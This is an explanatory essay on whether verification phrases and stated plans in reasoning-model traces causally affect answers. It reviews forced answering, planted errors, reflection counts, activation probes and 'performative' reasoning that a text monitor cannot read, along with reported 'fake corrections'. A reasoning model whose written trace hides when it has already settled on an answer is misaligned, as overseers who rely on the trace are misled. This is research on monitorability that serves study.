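# Do announced checks and stated plans change what a reasoning model does next?

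## What it would mean for a check or a plan to matter

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working, called a trace, before it gives a final answer. The trace often opens with a plan, reaches an answer, and then continues with "wait, let me double-check". Researchers disagree about how much these sentences affect what the model does. A stated check may help the model reach a right answer, or the model may have learned to put such phrases after answers, with no effect on what it does next. The same goes for a stated plan. The disagreement has practical consequences because some monitoring systems and measures of uncertainty already treat words like "wait" as evidence of reasoning, as Kou, Hou and colleagues note in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026).

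Here is an invented trace, small enough to take apart. The question is how many divisors 360 has.

> I'll factor 360, then add one to each exponent and multiply. 360 = 2³ · 3² · 5, so the exponents are 3, 2 and 1. That gives 4 · 3 · 2 = 24. Wait, let me check. 4 · 3 = 12, and 12 · 2 = 24. Yes, 24.

The method is sound because a divisor of 360 contains zero to three 2s, zero to two 3s, and zero or one 5, which makes 4 · 3 · 2 combinations. The opening sentence is a stated plan. The first "24" is a candidate answer, meaning a possible final answer named in the model's reasoning. The text after it is a reflection, meaning text that goes back over earlier work. It is also an announced check, because it includes a statement that the model is verifying something. The reflection opens with the revision marker "Wait".

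### How a trace gets written, and what the reward covers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a chain of states. The state at step t is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The model uses that state to compute a probability for every possible next token, a sampler picks one, and the new state is the old one with that token added to the end. The model also reuses internal activations from earlier positions, but the text determines those too.

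Earlier text can affect later text because it is part of the input to every later step, but the model may give a sentence almost no weight. Suppose a model has multiplied 4, 3 and 2 to get 24, and then writes "wait, let me check". The 24 is already in its input, so the next few words could come from multiplying the numbers again, or from copying the 24 and following a learned pattern in which "let me check" usually leads to "yes". Both routes can produce the same text. An experimenter can try to tell them apart by editing the trace and letting the model continue, since editing the text changes the whole state.

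The best-known recipe for producing such traces leaves the working ungraded. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a model called R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one that no one had first fine-tuned on examples of reasoning (the usual name is zero-RL). For each question the model wrote 16 traces. A rule-based program rewarded each for a correct final answer and for putting the working between the required tags. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then compares each trace's reward Rᵢ with those of its group:

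Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Liu and colleagues explain that every token in trace i gets the same Aᵢ. Suppose, ignoring the tags, that eight of sixteen traces on the divisor problem end at the correct answer, 24, and the other eight do not. Each correct trace then gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. In a correct trace, the factorisation and "wait, let me check" both get +1, whether or not the check had any effect.

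This kind of training can favour real checks. A check that corrects a wrong answer raises the reward of its trace, and that effect should accumulate over many thousands of samples. But an idle check doesn't lower the reward if the answer was right anyway and length isn't penalised, so idle checks can persist too.

DeepSeek-AI judged only the tags in R1-Zero's reasoning trace, but it judged more of the trace when training the full R1 model. It began with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking, added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and had a safety model score the entire response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary. None of these extra rewards depended on whether a check would catch a mistake.

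### The "aha moment", and some older tests

One passage in DeepSeek's report did a lot to start the argument. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink. It also found that the model's use of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to seven-fold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. Over the whole run, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

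This is thin evidence about what the reflections do. In the printed example, the second attempt starts by squaring both sides, as the first did, and the example ends before any answer. Counts of reflective words rose along with accuracy, but that would also happen if training had reinforced a harmless habit while improving the model's skill. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum trace length at step 8,200, around the time the use of "wait" rose sharply, and it reports that this change made both length and performance jump.

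Liu and colleagues then put 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found that its answers already contained "aha" and "wait". One answer says "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking" and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in Pascal's triangle. They found more reflection in R1-Zero than in the base model, but reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. This may be only weak evidence against the value of reflection, because a model could reflect more on questions it finds hard, so even useful reflections would often accompany wrong answers. Kou and colleagues trace the wording itself mostly to training data rather than to reinforcement learning.

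Better methods than counting words already existed. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) started from the observation that a model's reasoning may not cause its answer, even though the reasoning comes first. The model studied was a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predates reasoning models. When prompted to think step by step, it wrote about four sentences per question on eight multiple-choice tasks.

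"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once, a procedure now often called forced answering. If the answer after one sentence is the same as the answer after four, the last three probably weren't needed. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model carried on from there. The results varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the written reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The paper also scored each test on a scale where 0 means the answer never changed. AQuA got 0.44 for truncation and 0.52 for planted errors, compared with 0.02 and 0.07 for the easiest science set.

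Answers can depend heavily on reasoning that barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet answers depended on it more than on any other task except AQuA. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, which did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing steps alone don't explain the gains from reasoning. Paraphrased reasoning performed about as well as the original, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

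The planted-error test is ambiguous in a way that matters much more now than it did in 2023. If the answer stays the same after an error is inserted, the model may have ignored the altered sentence, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Lanham and colleagues' score counts both as reasoning written after the fact. That may be tolerable for four-sentence traces, but when a model's traces are full of announced checks, these are the two cases one most wants to tell apart.

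### Four questions about one trace

Labelling the text doesn't distinguish these cases either. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of zero-RL on open base models, had GPT-4o label passages as "verification" where the model systematically checks intermediate results, and as "subgoal setting" where it breaks a problem into smaller steps. A judge like this would presumably find both in the divisor trace, but it sees only the wording, which would be the same if the check had no effect on what the model did next.

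I think it helps to keep four questions apart, because people often answer one and draw conclusions about another.

- Does the check change the answer? In the divisor trace it doesn't: 24 before, 24 after. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, who define a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next, call this kind confirmatory. A corrective reflection turns a wrong answer into a right one.
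- Does the answer depend on the content of the check? Change "12 · 2 = 24" to "12 · 2 = 26", or delete the check, and see whether the final answer moves.
- Would the check have caught an error? Give the model a copy in which the exponents read 3, 2 and 0, so that the product comes to 4 · 3 · 1 = 12, and see whether it finds the missing factor of 2.
- Does the plan constrain the later steps? Replace the first sentence with "I'll list the divisors in pairs", cut everything after it, and see whether the model starts on 1 × 360 and 2 × 180 or goes back to exponents.

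A check or a plan can matter in one sense and not in another. Suppose a model reports whatever number its check ends on. Its answer depends on the check's content, but the check would still miss every error. The check in the trace, taken at face value as a real recalculation, redoes only the last multiplication. If the model had misread the exponents, the check would have confirmed 12 with correct arithmetic. It can therefore catch a slip in that multiplication but not a misread exponent, while the plan may be governing every step.

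A check or plan is functional if its content affects later steps or the answer, or would have affected them had there been an error. A decorative step reads like reasoning but has almost no measured causal effect on the answer.

### The silent smoke alarm

To judge whether a check or plan matters, we need to know what would have happened otherwise, as well as what did happen. A smoke alarm that has been silent all year may be working in a house with no fires, or it may have a dead battery. You can't tell which unless you also know how many fires there were and what the alarm did during them.

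When an announced check ends in "yes, 24", the confirmation doesn't show whether the check would have caught a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues find that over 90% of reflections are confirmatory, but we can't tell from that rate alone whether checks work. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that a model's first answers are right 95% of the time. A perfect check would confirm 95% of them and a check that never objects would confirm 100%, a difference of only five percentage points. A rate of 97% could come from a check that catches 60% of errors and never raises a false alarm, or from one that objects to 3% of answers at random.

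The way out is to light a match. Kou and colleagues do this by taking a run of correct steps, making a copy with one arithmetic error in it, and having the model continue both. They record how often a revision marker appears within two sentences. The rate after an error is the hit rate (HR) and the rate after correct steps is the false-alarm rate (FA). From these they compute

d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

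where z converts a rate into its position on a normal curve. The random objector has equal rates and so a d′ of zero. A hit rate of 60% with a false-alarm rate of 1% gives about 2.6. A second number, c = −½[z(HR) + z(FA)], measures how readily the alarm goes off at all, because a model that writes "wait" after everything will have a splendid hit rate. Even a high d′ only shows that "wait" tracks errors. A model can write the word in the right place and then fail to repair the step.

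### Search or habit

Testing whether checks and plans affect what a model does next can help show whether it is searching toward a goal or repeating a verbal habit. A system that searches keeps track of its goal, tries something, compares the result with the goal, and changes course if they don't match, so it should behave differently after a failed test than after a passed one. If the model has merely learned that phrases like "wait, let me check" and "yes" tend to follow answers, it should produce them about as often whether the answer is right or wrong. A check is therefore some evidence of search if its result changes what the model does next, and some evidence of habit if it doesn't.

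Neither inference is safe, though. A smoke alarm reliably detects smoke without searching for anything. A model could likewise learn that people write "wait" after strings like "12 · 2 = 26", and react to such strings reliably without representing the goal of counting divisors. Inferring goal-directed search from working checks would take more evidence, such as different repairs for different errors, or a change of method when the first method can't succeed.

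Conversely, a check that has no effect on the answer may come after the real work is done. The model may have already compared alternatives before it wrote the first "24", either in its activations or earlier in the text. A check that has no effect on an easy problem may also matter on a hard one, so a finding from the 360 problem won't necessarily apply to harder problems.

### Which models anyone can test

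Researchers need full traces to count checks, and a model that will continue from an altered trace to test the effect of editing one. To look for a comparison the model makes without writing it down, they need its activations. Outside researchers therefore need open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and many are available. Kang and colleagues studied eight, from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-8B, Magistral-Small and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Kou and colleagues used OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from pretraining onwards, which makes it possible to see when a habit appears during training.

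The closed developers show much less. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* states that no display setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. API users can get only a summary written by a different model, and on the newest models even that is off by default. The full reasoning is sent encrypted, and the server ignores any text a user adds to an omitted thinking block before sending it back. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the switch to summaries came with Claude 4.

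OpenAI likewise offers developers summaries on request, encrypted reasoning they can pass back, and a count of reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves, according to its *Reasoning models*, a guide written around GPT-5.5. The company's open-weight models are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to return their raw reasoning and says the company's hosted models won't offer this for now. Google's Gemini models return only the final output unless a developer turns on summaries, according to *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese page of Google's documentation. Another Japanese page, *Gemini の思考*, describes each thought step as an encrypted signature plus an optional summary.

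A summary can't replace the full trace for these purposes, because the model that writes it may drop a "wait" or turn three false starts into one clean line. A count of reflections would then measure the summariser's edits. Outsiders also can't plant an error in a trace they can't read or edit. When a closed model acts, they can still compare the plan it announces with the steps it then takes. But the published evidence that depends on access to the trace comes mostly from open models, and we can only guess how far it applies to the strongest closed ones.

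## Counting how often reflection changes the answer

The simplest test of reflection is to compare a model's answers before and after it, many times over. Kang and colleagues did this with eight open-weight models. Reflection looks a good deal more useful when judged against the number of wrong answers there were to fix than it does in their headline figures, where it looks close to useless.

### Turning a trace into a list of answers

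Kang and colleagues number the lines of a trace and pass it, together with the problem, to another language model, gpt-oss-120b. This extractor lists every line that states an answer or leaves only a trivial step to one. If the problem asks for the remainder of N after division by 1,000, and a line reads N = 2016, the extractor records 16. It doesn't have to solve the problem, only to recognise what the problem asks for. A rule-based program then marks each candidate answer right (T) or wrong (F). Each pair of neighbouring candidates falls into one of five types:

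| Type | Answer before and after the reflection | Label |
|---|---|---|
| T→T | right, then right again | confirmatory |
| F→F (same) | wrong, then the same wrong answer | confirmatory |
| F→F (different) | wrong, then another wrong answer | neither |
| F→T | wrong, then right | corrective |
| T→F | right, then wrong | neither |

The divisor trace goes from "24" to "Yes, 24", so it contributes one T→T. Suppose the model had instead misread an exponent and written 12, confirmed 12, then noticed the missing factor and written 24. That trace would contribute one F→F (same) and one F→T.

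Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five mathematics benchmarks. The 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions got 32 traces each, or 56% of the total. The rest came from 83 problems from AMC, an easier competition, 675 from Olympiad Bench, and 500 from MATH-500, the easiest for current models. Counts pooled over all traces therefore give more weight to hard problems.

Four people checked the extractor on 100 traces and accepted 94% of its 426 candidates. They judged only the lines it had picked out, so that figure doesn't cover answers it missed. The extractor is instructed to record every restatement, so "therefore 24" followed by a boxed 24 counts as a confirmatory reflection even if the model checked nothing in between. A 6% error rate is also large compared with the changes being studied. If the extractor misreads one right answer in the middle of a trace, the count shows a change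 from right to wrong (T→F) and another from wrong to right (F→T), though neither happened.

### The headline figures

More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a correct one (F→T). Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, though the average token counts in their appendix give a range closer to 15% to 41%. Accuracy, averaged over the five benchmarks, rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first candidate and the final answer.

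They also found that models reflect more on easier problems, and took this as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. Six of the eight models stated more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, the easier set, than on AIME. Magistral-Small, for example, averaged 9.3 on MATH-500 and about 4 on AIME. The exceptions were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b. "More reflection" here means more stated answers or a larger share of the trace. All eight models wrote fewer tokens after the first answer on MATH-500 than on either AIME set.

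How much a model checks its answer also depends on things other than difficulty. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) located the first candidate answer in the same way and compared traces on ordinary prompts with traces on problems that came with a long input. The long input shortened the text before the first candidate by 12.4% and the text after it by 36.1%. If models checked only as much as the problem required, a long input shouldn't make so much difference.

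### What to divide by

Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, and the first answer is right in 800 of them. The traces contain 2,000 reflections in total. Of these, 30 turn a wrong answer into the right one, 10 turn a right answer into a wrong one, and 60 replace one wrong answer with another. The other 1,900 don't change the answer. Assume that no trace changes between right and wrong more than once.

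- Confirmatory reflections: 1,900 / 2,000 = 95%
- Corrective reflections: 30 / 2,000 = 1.5%
- Wrong first answers repaired: 30 / 200 = 15%
- Change in accuracy: (30 − 10) / 1,000 = +2 points

All four numbers come from the same traces. The first two are similar to the published ones and suggest that checking has little effect. The third shows that checking fixes about one mistake in seven, which is poor but well above zero.

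Even perfect checks would mostly confirm the current answer, and including restatements distorts the count further. Adding 2,000 lines that only repeat the current answer halves the share of lines that correct an answer to 0.75%, although the model still corrects 15% of its wrong first answers.

Kang and colleagues don't report how often wrong first answers are repaired, but their appendix gives the accuracy of the first candidate and of the final answer for each model and benchmark. The rise in accuracy equals the share of answers repaired minus the share spoiled. Dividing that rise by the share of first answers that were wrong gives a net repair rate, which is a lower bound on the true repair rate. The last three columns below are calculated this way.

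| Model | First answer right, average (%) | Final answer right, average (%) | Net repair, average | Net repair, AIME 2025 | Net repair, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11% | 8% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8% | 2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19% | 9% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8% | 8% | 34% |
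| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15% | 10% | 33% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17% | 8% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14% | 3% | 67% |

The constructed 15% is within the real range of averages, 7% to 19%, but net repair rates vary widely between benchmarks. No model's rate exceeds 10% on AIME 2025, while two models remove two thirds of their errors on MATH-500. The counts are small, though. DeepSeek-R1-0528 got 24 first answers and 8 final answers wrong on MATH-500. The difference between benchmarks weakens the complaint that models reflect on the wrong problems, because most of them restate and recheck the most on the benchmark where rechecking fixes the largest share of mistakes.

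One explanation is that mistakes on easy problems are often slips, which a second pass can catch, while a wrong AIME answer more often comes from a wrong idea that the second pass repeats. Another is that some of the counted corrections may only complete or reformat an answer. AIME answers are always whole numbers, but MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench also ask for fractions, expressions and lists of solutions, so the first recorded candidate may be half a list, or the right value in the wrong form. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found something similar when they followed DeepSeek-R1 and another open model, QwQ, past their first answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers, and all five changes were to formatting. QwQ fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

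*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results less favorable to reflection. It compares the first full solution in a trace with the later ones on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Its percentages leave out cases where both were right. When recalculated as a share of wrong first solutions, the repair rate is 5% to 8% on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on GPQA-Diamond. The AIME figures roughly agree with the table above, but in all five models *FoE* tested, later solutions spoiled a right answer more often than they repaired a wrong one. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Kang and colleagues, whose eight models all gained accuracy on AIME 2025. One possible reason is that *FoE* scores the later solutions rather than the final answers, and a model can write a bad alternative and then return to its first answer.

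### Stopping at the first answer

Counting covers only traces that ran to the end, but Kang and colleagues also tested stopping early. They trained a small classifier to flag sentences that contain a candidate answer, and cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first flag. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the traces got 29.9% shorter. In the count, first candidates were 81.2% accurate, so on average the two methods give similar estimates of what the later text contributes.

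The two scores agree less well on individual benchmarks, and the differences help address the concern about formatting. On MATH-500, the extractor and verifier had scored Qwen3-8B's first candidates at 92.2%, but the model reached 94.4% when it had to stop there. On Olympiad Bench, the scores were 72.7% and 76.9%. Some first answers were apparently correct but had been marked wrong. On both AIME sets, the stopped model scored lower than its first candidates had, perhaps because the classifier sometimes mistook an intermediate result for an answer.

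Even so, reflection in this intervention had a real effect on the easy benchmark. Qwen3-8B's error rate on MATH-500 was 2.6% with its full reasoning and 5.6% without the part after the first answer. Whatever the model does after its first answer roughly halves its errors and takes up about half the tokens.

A more selective version adds a second classifier, which reads only the problem and lets the model continue to its third candidate answer if reflection seems likely to correct anything. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens. Less aggressive settings saved 12% and lost one point. Most of the loss remained, but the improvement suggests that the question partly predicts whether reflection will help.

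### What models learn from reflective traces

It is odd that fine-tuning on traces full of reflections works so well if those reflections rarely change the answer. To investigate, Kang and colleagues used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B had written on a large set of mathematics problems. They kept traces that ended with the right answer and contained it more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, ending the reasoning at the first through sixth candidate answers, and had the model that wrote it produce a final response for each version. They dropped the under 0.5% of cases in which the final response gave a different answer. They then trimmed each of the six resulting training sets to 28 million tokens and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

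With traces from Qwen3-8B, the cut-at-6 models beat the cut-at-1 models by 4.05 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and reflection for 0.3, even though the cut-at-6 models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. So training on reflective text mostly improved the work that comes before reflection. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflection accounted for a larger share of the gain, 1.15 of 3.8 points (about 30%), and better first answers accounted for the other 2.65.

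The training sets differ in the number of questions as well as in reflection. Longer traces use up a token budget faster, so the cut-at-6 set covered 3,405 questions and the cut-at-1 set 6,754. One would expect training on half as many questions to hurt, which makes the cut-at-6 result more impressive as a practical finding. But the experiment compares two ways to use 28 million tokens, so it can't isolate what reflection adds.

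Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show the learner several approaches to one problem. Another possibility is that the learner starts checking its work before it reaches its first answer, in which case the benefit would be counted as part of the first answer. First answers used about the same number of tokens under every training set, which is some evidence against this, although a model could check more without using more tokens if it also wrote less unnecessary text.

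They also tried to train models to correct their own mistakes. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one Qwen3-8B trace in which a reflection corrected a wrong answer and another in which every answer was right. From these they built five training sets, with the share of corrective traces ranging from 0% to 100%. Raising that share didn't clearly make models better at correcting, at least with this many examples and at this model size. The chance that a right candidate answer followed a wrong one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend, and accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points.

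The pattern is similar for reinforcement learning. In two pairs of open models compared before and after this training, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points (at 7 billion parameters) and 4.6 points (at 32 billion), while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. By this measure, models improve mainly because their first answers need correction less often.

### Checks that come before any answer

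All of these figures count only changes made after the first candidate answer. If the model in the divisor example had written "wait, is 360 really 2³ · 3² · 5?" and fixed a wrong exponent before multiplying anything, the count would show a right first answer and no correction. On hard problems, counting this way leaves out most of the trace. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote about 12,000 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,700 after it.

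In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted checks of intermediate results anywhere in the trace. They had GPT-5 label each step in traces from four open models, three of which Kang and colleagues had also studied. Often a third or more of the steps were reflective. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the approach. Of these rechecks, 85% to 95% only confirmed the earlier result.

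Long and colleagues present this as further evidence of waste, consistent with the earlier count. But a remainder of 5% to 15% is several times the rate of F→T reflections after a first answer. At those rates, a trace of 200 steps would contain between one and six corrections. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 decided what counted as finding an error, whereas a rule-based program marked the final answers. The number of wrong intermediate results is also unknown, so we can't calculate a repair rate here either. Still, the comparison suggests that checks correct more errors on the way to an answer than after it.

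Jiang and colleagues found similar evidence when they inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces that signalled an error early in the reasoning. The model genuinely repaired the error 67.1% of the time when it was still on its first solution. In later solutions, 64.2% of responses were what they call fake corrections, where the model edits the text but continues with the faulty logic, and in another 31.1% it refused to correct anything, which leaves under 5% for genuine repairs. The later prompts are further from the original mistake, so distance may explain part of the drop.

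The first written answer is an imperfect starting point for other reasons. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that a model may settle on an answer well before writing one down, and that the answer it gives when forced to respond partway through its reasoning often changes for a few steps and then changes back. The count also misses changes of approach before the first answer, though *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such changes to be rare and not reliably helpful.

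### Prompted reflection and tasks outside mathematics

Mathematics suits this kind of counting because a program can mark the answers. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) chose a task with many acceptable answers but firm rules. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 comes to mind first. A valid item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy an item already in the test. Three language models judged each item, and any one of them could reject it.

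The reflection in this experiment happened between attempts. When the model failed an item, the researchers asked it to explain the failure and write advice for itself, then put that advice before the task and had it try again. The model therefore didn't have to notice that anything was wrong, so the results are better evidence of how it uses a critique than of what "wait" does in the middle of a trace.

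The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. Only failed items got a second attempt, so this share could not fall. Among second attempts that failed, 85.4% failed in the same category as the first, but Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that 74.7% would have matched by chance because a few kinds of failure were very common. The better evidence against reflection is that asking for a replacement with no advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, though written explanations of the failure did somewhat better on average. Much of the improvement may therefore come from trying again. Noise in the judging could add to it, because the judges agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

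Prompted reflection can do net harm when right answers are also open to revision. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, had five models in non-thinking mode review their own answers. The reviews made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a model abandoned a right answer, it had criticised something that was correct. The damage was greatest on easy questions, where the models had more right answers to lose. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, the balance depended on the subject. Adding a cue to reconsider and running each problem again raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, but in crosswords it corrected 5,380 answers and spoiled 5,004.

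The content of the prompt may also matter. Chen and colleagues took 62 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had double-checked a wrong answer without correcting it. They cut each trace just after that answer and gave the model instructions and examples for working out why an attempt had failed and what to change. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers. But all 62 were wrong to begin with, so we can't tell from this result how many right answers the same instructions would have overturned.

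## Finding out when the model has already settled on an answer

Counting starts from the first answer a model writes down, but the model may have settled on that answer earlier. If a model is already set to answer 24 before it factors 360, neither the multiplication nor the check changes the answer. Researchers test for this by stopping at many points in a trace and predicting the model's final answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of making that prediction, using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. It found that whether a model commits early depends heavily on how hard the question is.

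### Three readings of an unfinished trace

Both benchmarks are multiple choice with four options. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a broad exam that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond requires multi-step reasoning about graduate-level science. Each paragraph of a trace counted as one step. The target was the letter the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct.

The first reading is forced answering, for which they also recorded the probability the model gave each letter.

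The attention probe is a small classifier that takes one layer's activations for every token so far, averages them using learned weights, and turns the result into a probability for each answer letter. Boppana and colleagues trained it on traces cut at random points so that it would work at any length. On R1's MMLU traces, it predicted the final letter correctly 88.0% of the time, averaged over positions. An ordinary linear probe, which uses one token at a time, was correct 31.9% of the time, close to guessing. Predicting the answer reliably seems to require combining information across tokens.

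An attention probe trained on random labels got 28.2%, which the paper takes as evidence that the probe reads the answer out of the model instead of solving the question itself. This is a weak control, because nothing trained on random labels could predict the answers to new questions. The better argument is that the probe is just a weighted average followed by a linear step, which is too simple to do much scientific reasoning on its own.

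For the third reading, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text. It was told to infer which letter the writer was leaning towards, without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. If the probe and forced answering predict the final letter well while this monitor can't, the reasoning model has an answer available that its text doesn't show. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. Some of the monitor's lag comes from its instructions, though, because it was told to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

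### The performativity rate

To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues divided each trace into bins of 5% of its length, fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and compared the slopes:

performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They calculated the same quantity with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
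|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In a made-up example, the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 85% to 95% over a trace, while the monitor's rises from 15% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.80, so the rate is 0.70. The probe can predict the answer well almost from the start, but the monitor can't do so from the text until later. If both accuracies rise from 35% to 85%, the rate is zero, and each new paragraph improves both by about the same amount.

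But the rate would also be zero if the probe rose from 60% to 90% and the monitor from 20% to 50%, even though the probe would stay 40 points ahead. A low rate is therefore informative only if the readings also start close together. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods start close together, near chance.

The probes were also trained on MMLU traces and applied to GPQA-Diamond without retraining, which could distort the comparison between the benchmarks. Their average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was only 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b, and a less accurate probe would make the model seem to settle on its answer later. Forced answering needs no training and gives similar rates, so the probe probably isn't the cause of the difference between benchmarks.

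### Difficulty, and the size of the model

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the first step. In one R1 trace about the phrase "New World Order", the probe assigned the eventual answer a probability of over 90% before any reasoning. That probability held steady while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy climbed gradually for all three methods.

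Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Average probe accuracy was 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5% at 7 billion, 71.8% at 14 billion and 73.4% at 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for the full 671-billion-parameter R1. For the smallest model, probe accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Smaller models also showed a smaller gap between probe and monitor early on. The trend isn't smooth, since the 7B, 14B and 32B curves look much alike and most of the 14B model's probes failed to decode the answer. The full R1 also differs from the Qwen-based models in more than size.

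Results from ordinary instruction-tuned models fit the same pattern. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five models of up to 9 billion parameters to predict each model's final answer from the last token before its reasoning began. They measured the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On judging whether a social interaction is acceptable, every model's probe scored above 0.99. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that when two Qwen 2.5 models had to answer grade-school arithmetic problems after one step of reasoning, they were right on under 5% of the problems they eventually got right.

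Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that when a model settles on an answer depends more on the model family than on the task. They made gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Confidence usually jumped at one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the rise at that sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's.

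However, Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. We would expect the earliest commitment on those questions, and MMLU-Redux probably contains many of them. The two studies may have looked at different ranges of difficulty, so both could be right. A model may settle almost at once on answers it can recall, and model families may differ in how much they write after settling on the rest.

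### Do reconsiderations go with doubt?

Boppana and colleagues also looked at the individual sentences where a model seems to change course. They used Gemini to label each step as a backtrack (the model corrects earlier reasoning), a realization (a new insight changes the direction), a reconsideration (the model questions earlier reasoning) or none of these. They then separated the traces in which the probe gave the final answer at least 90% throughout. On MMLU this was 215 of 522 traces for R1 and 124 of 514 for gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the number of events per step.

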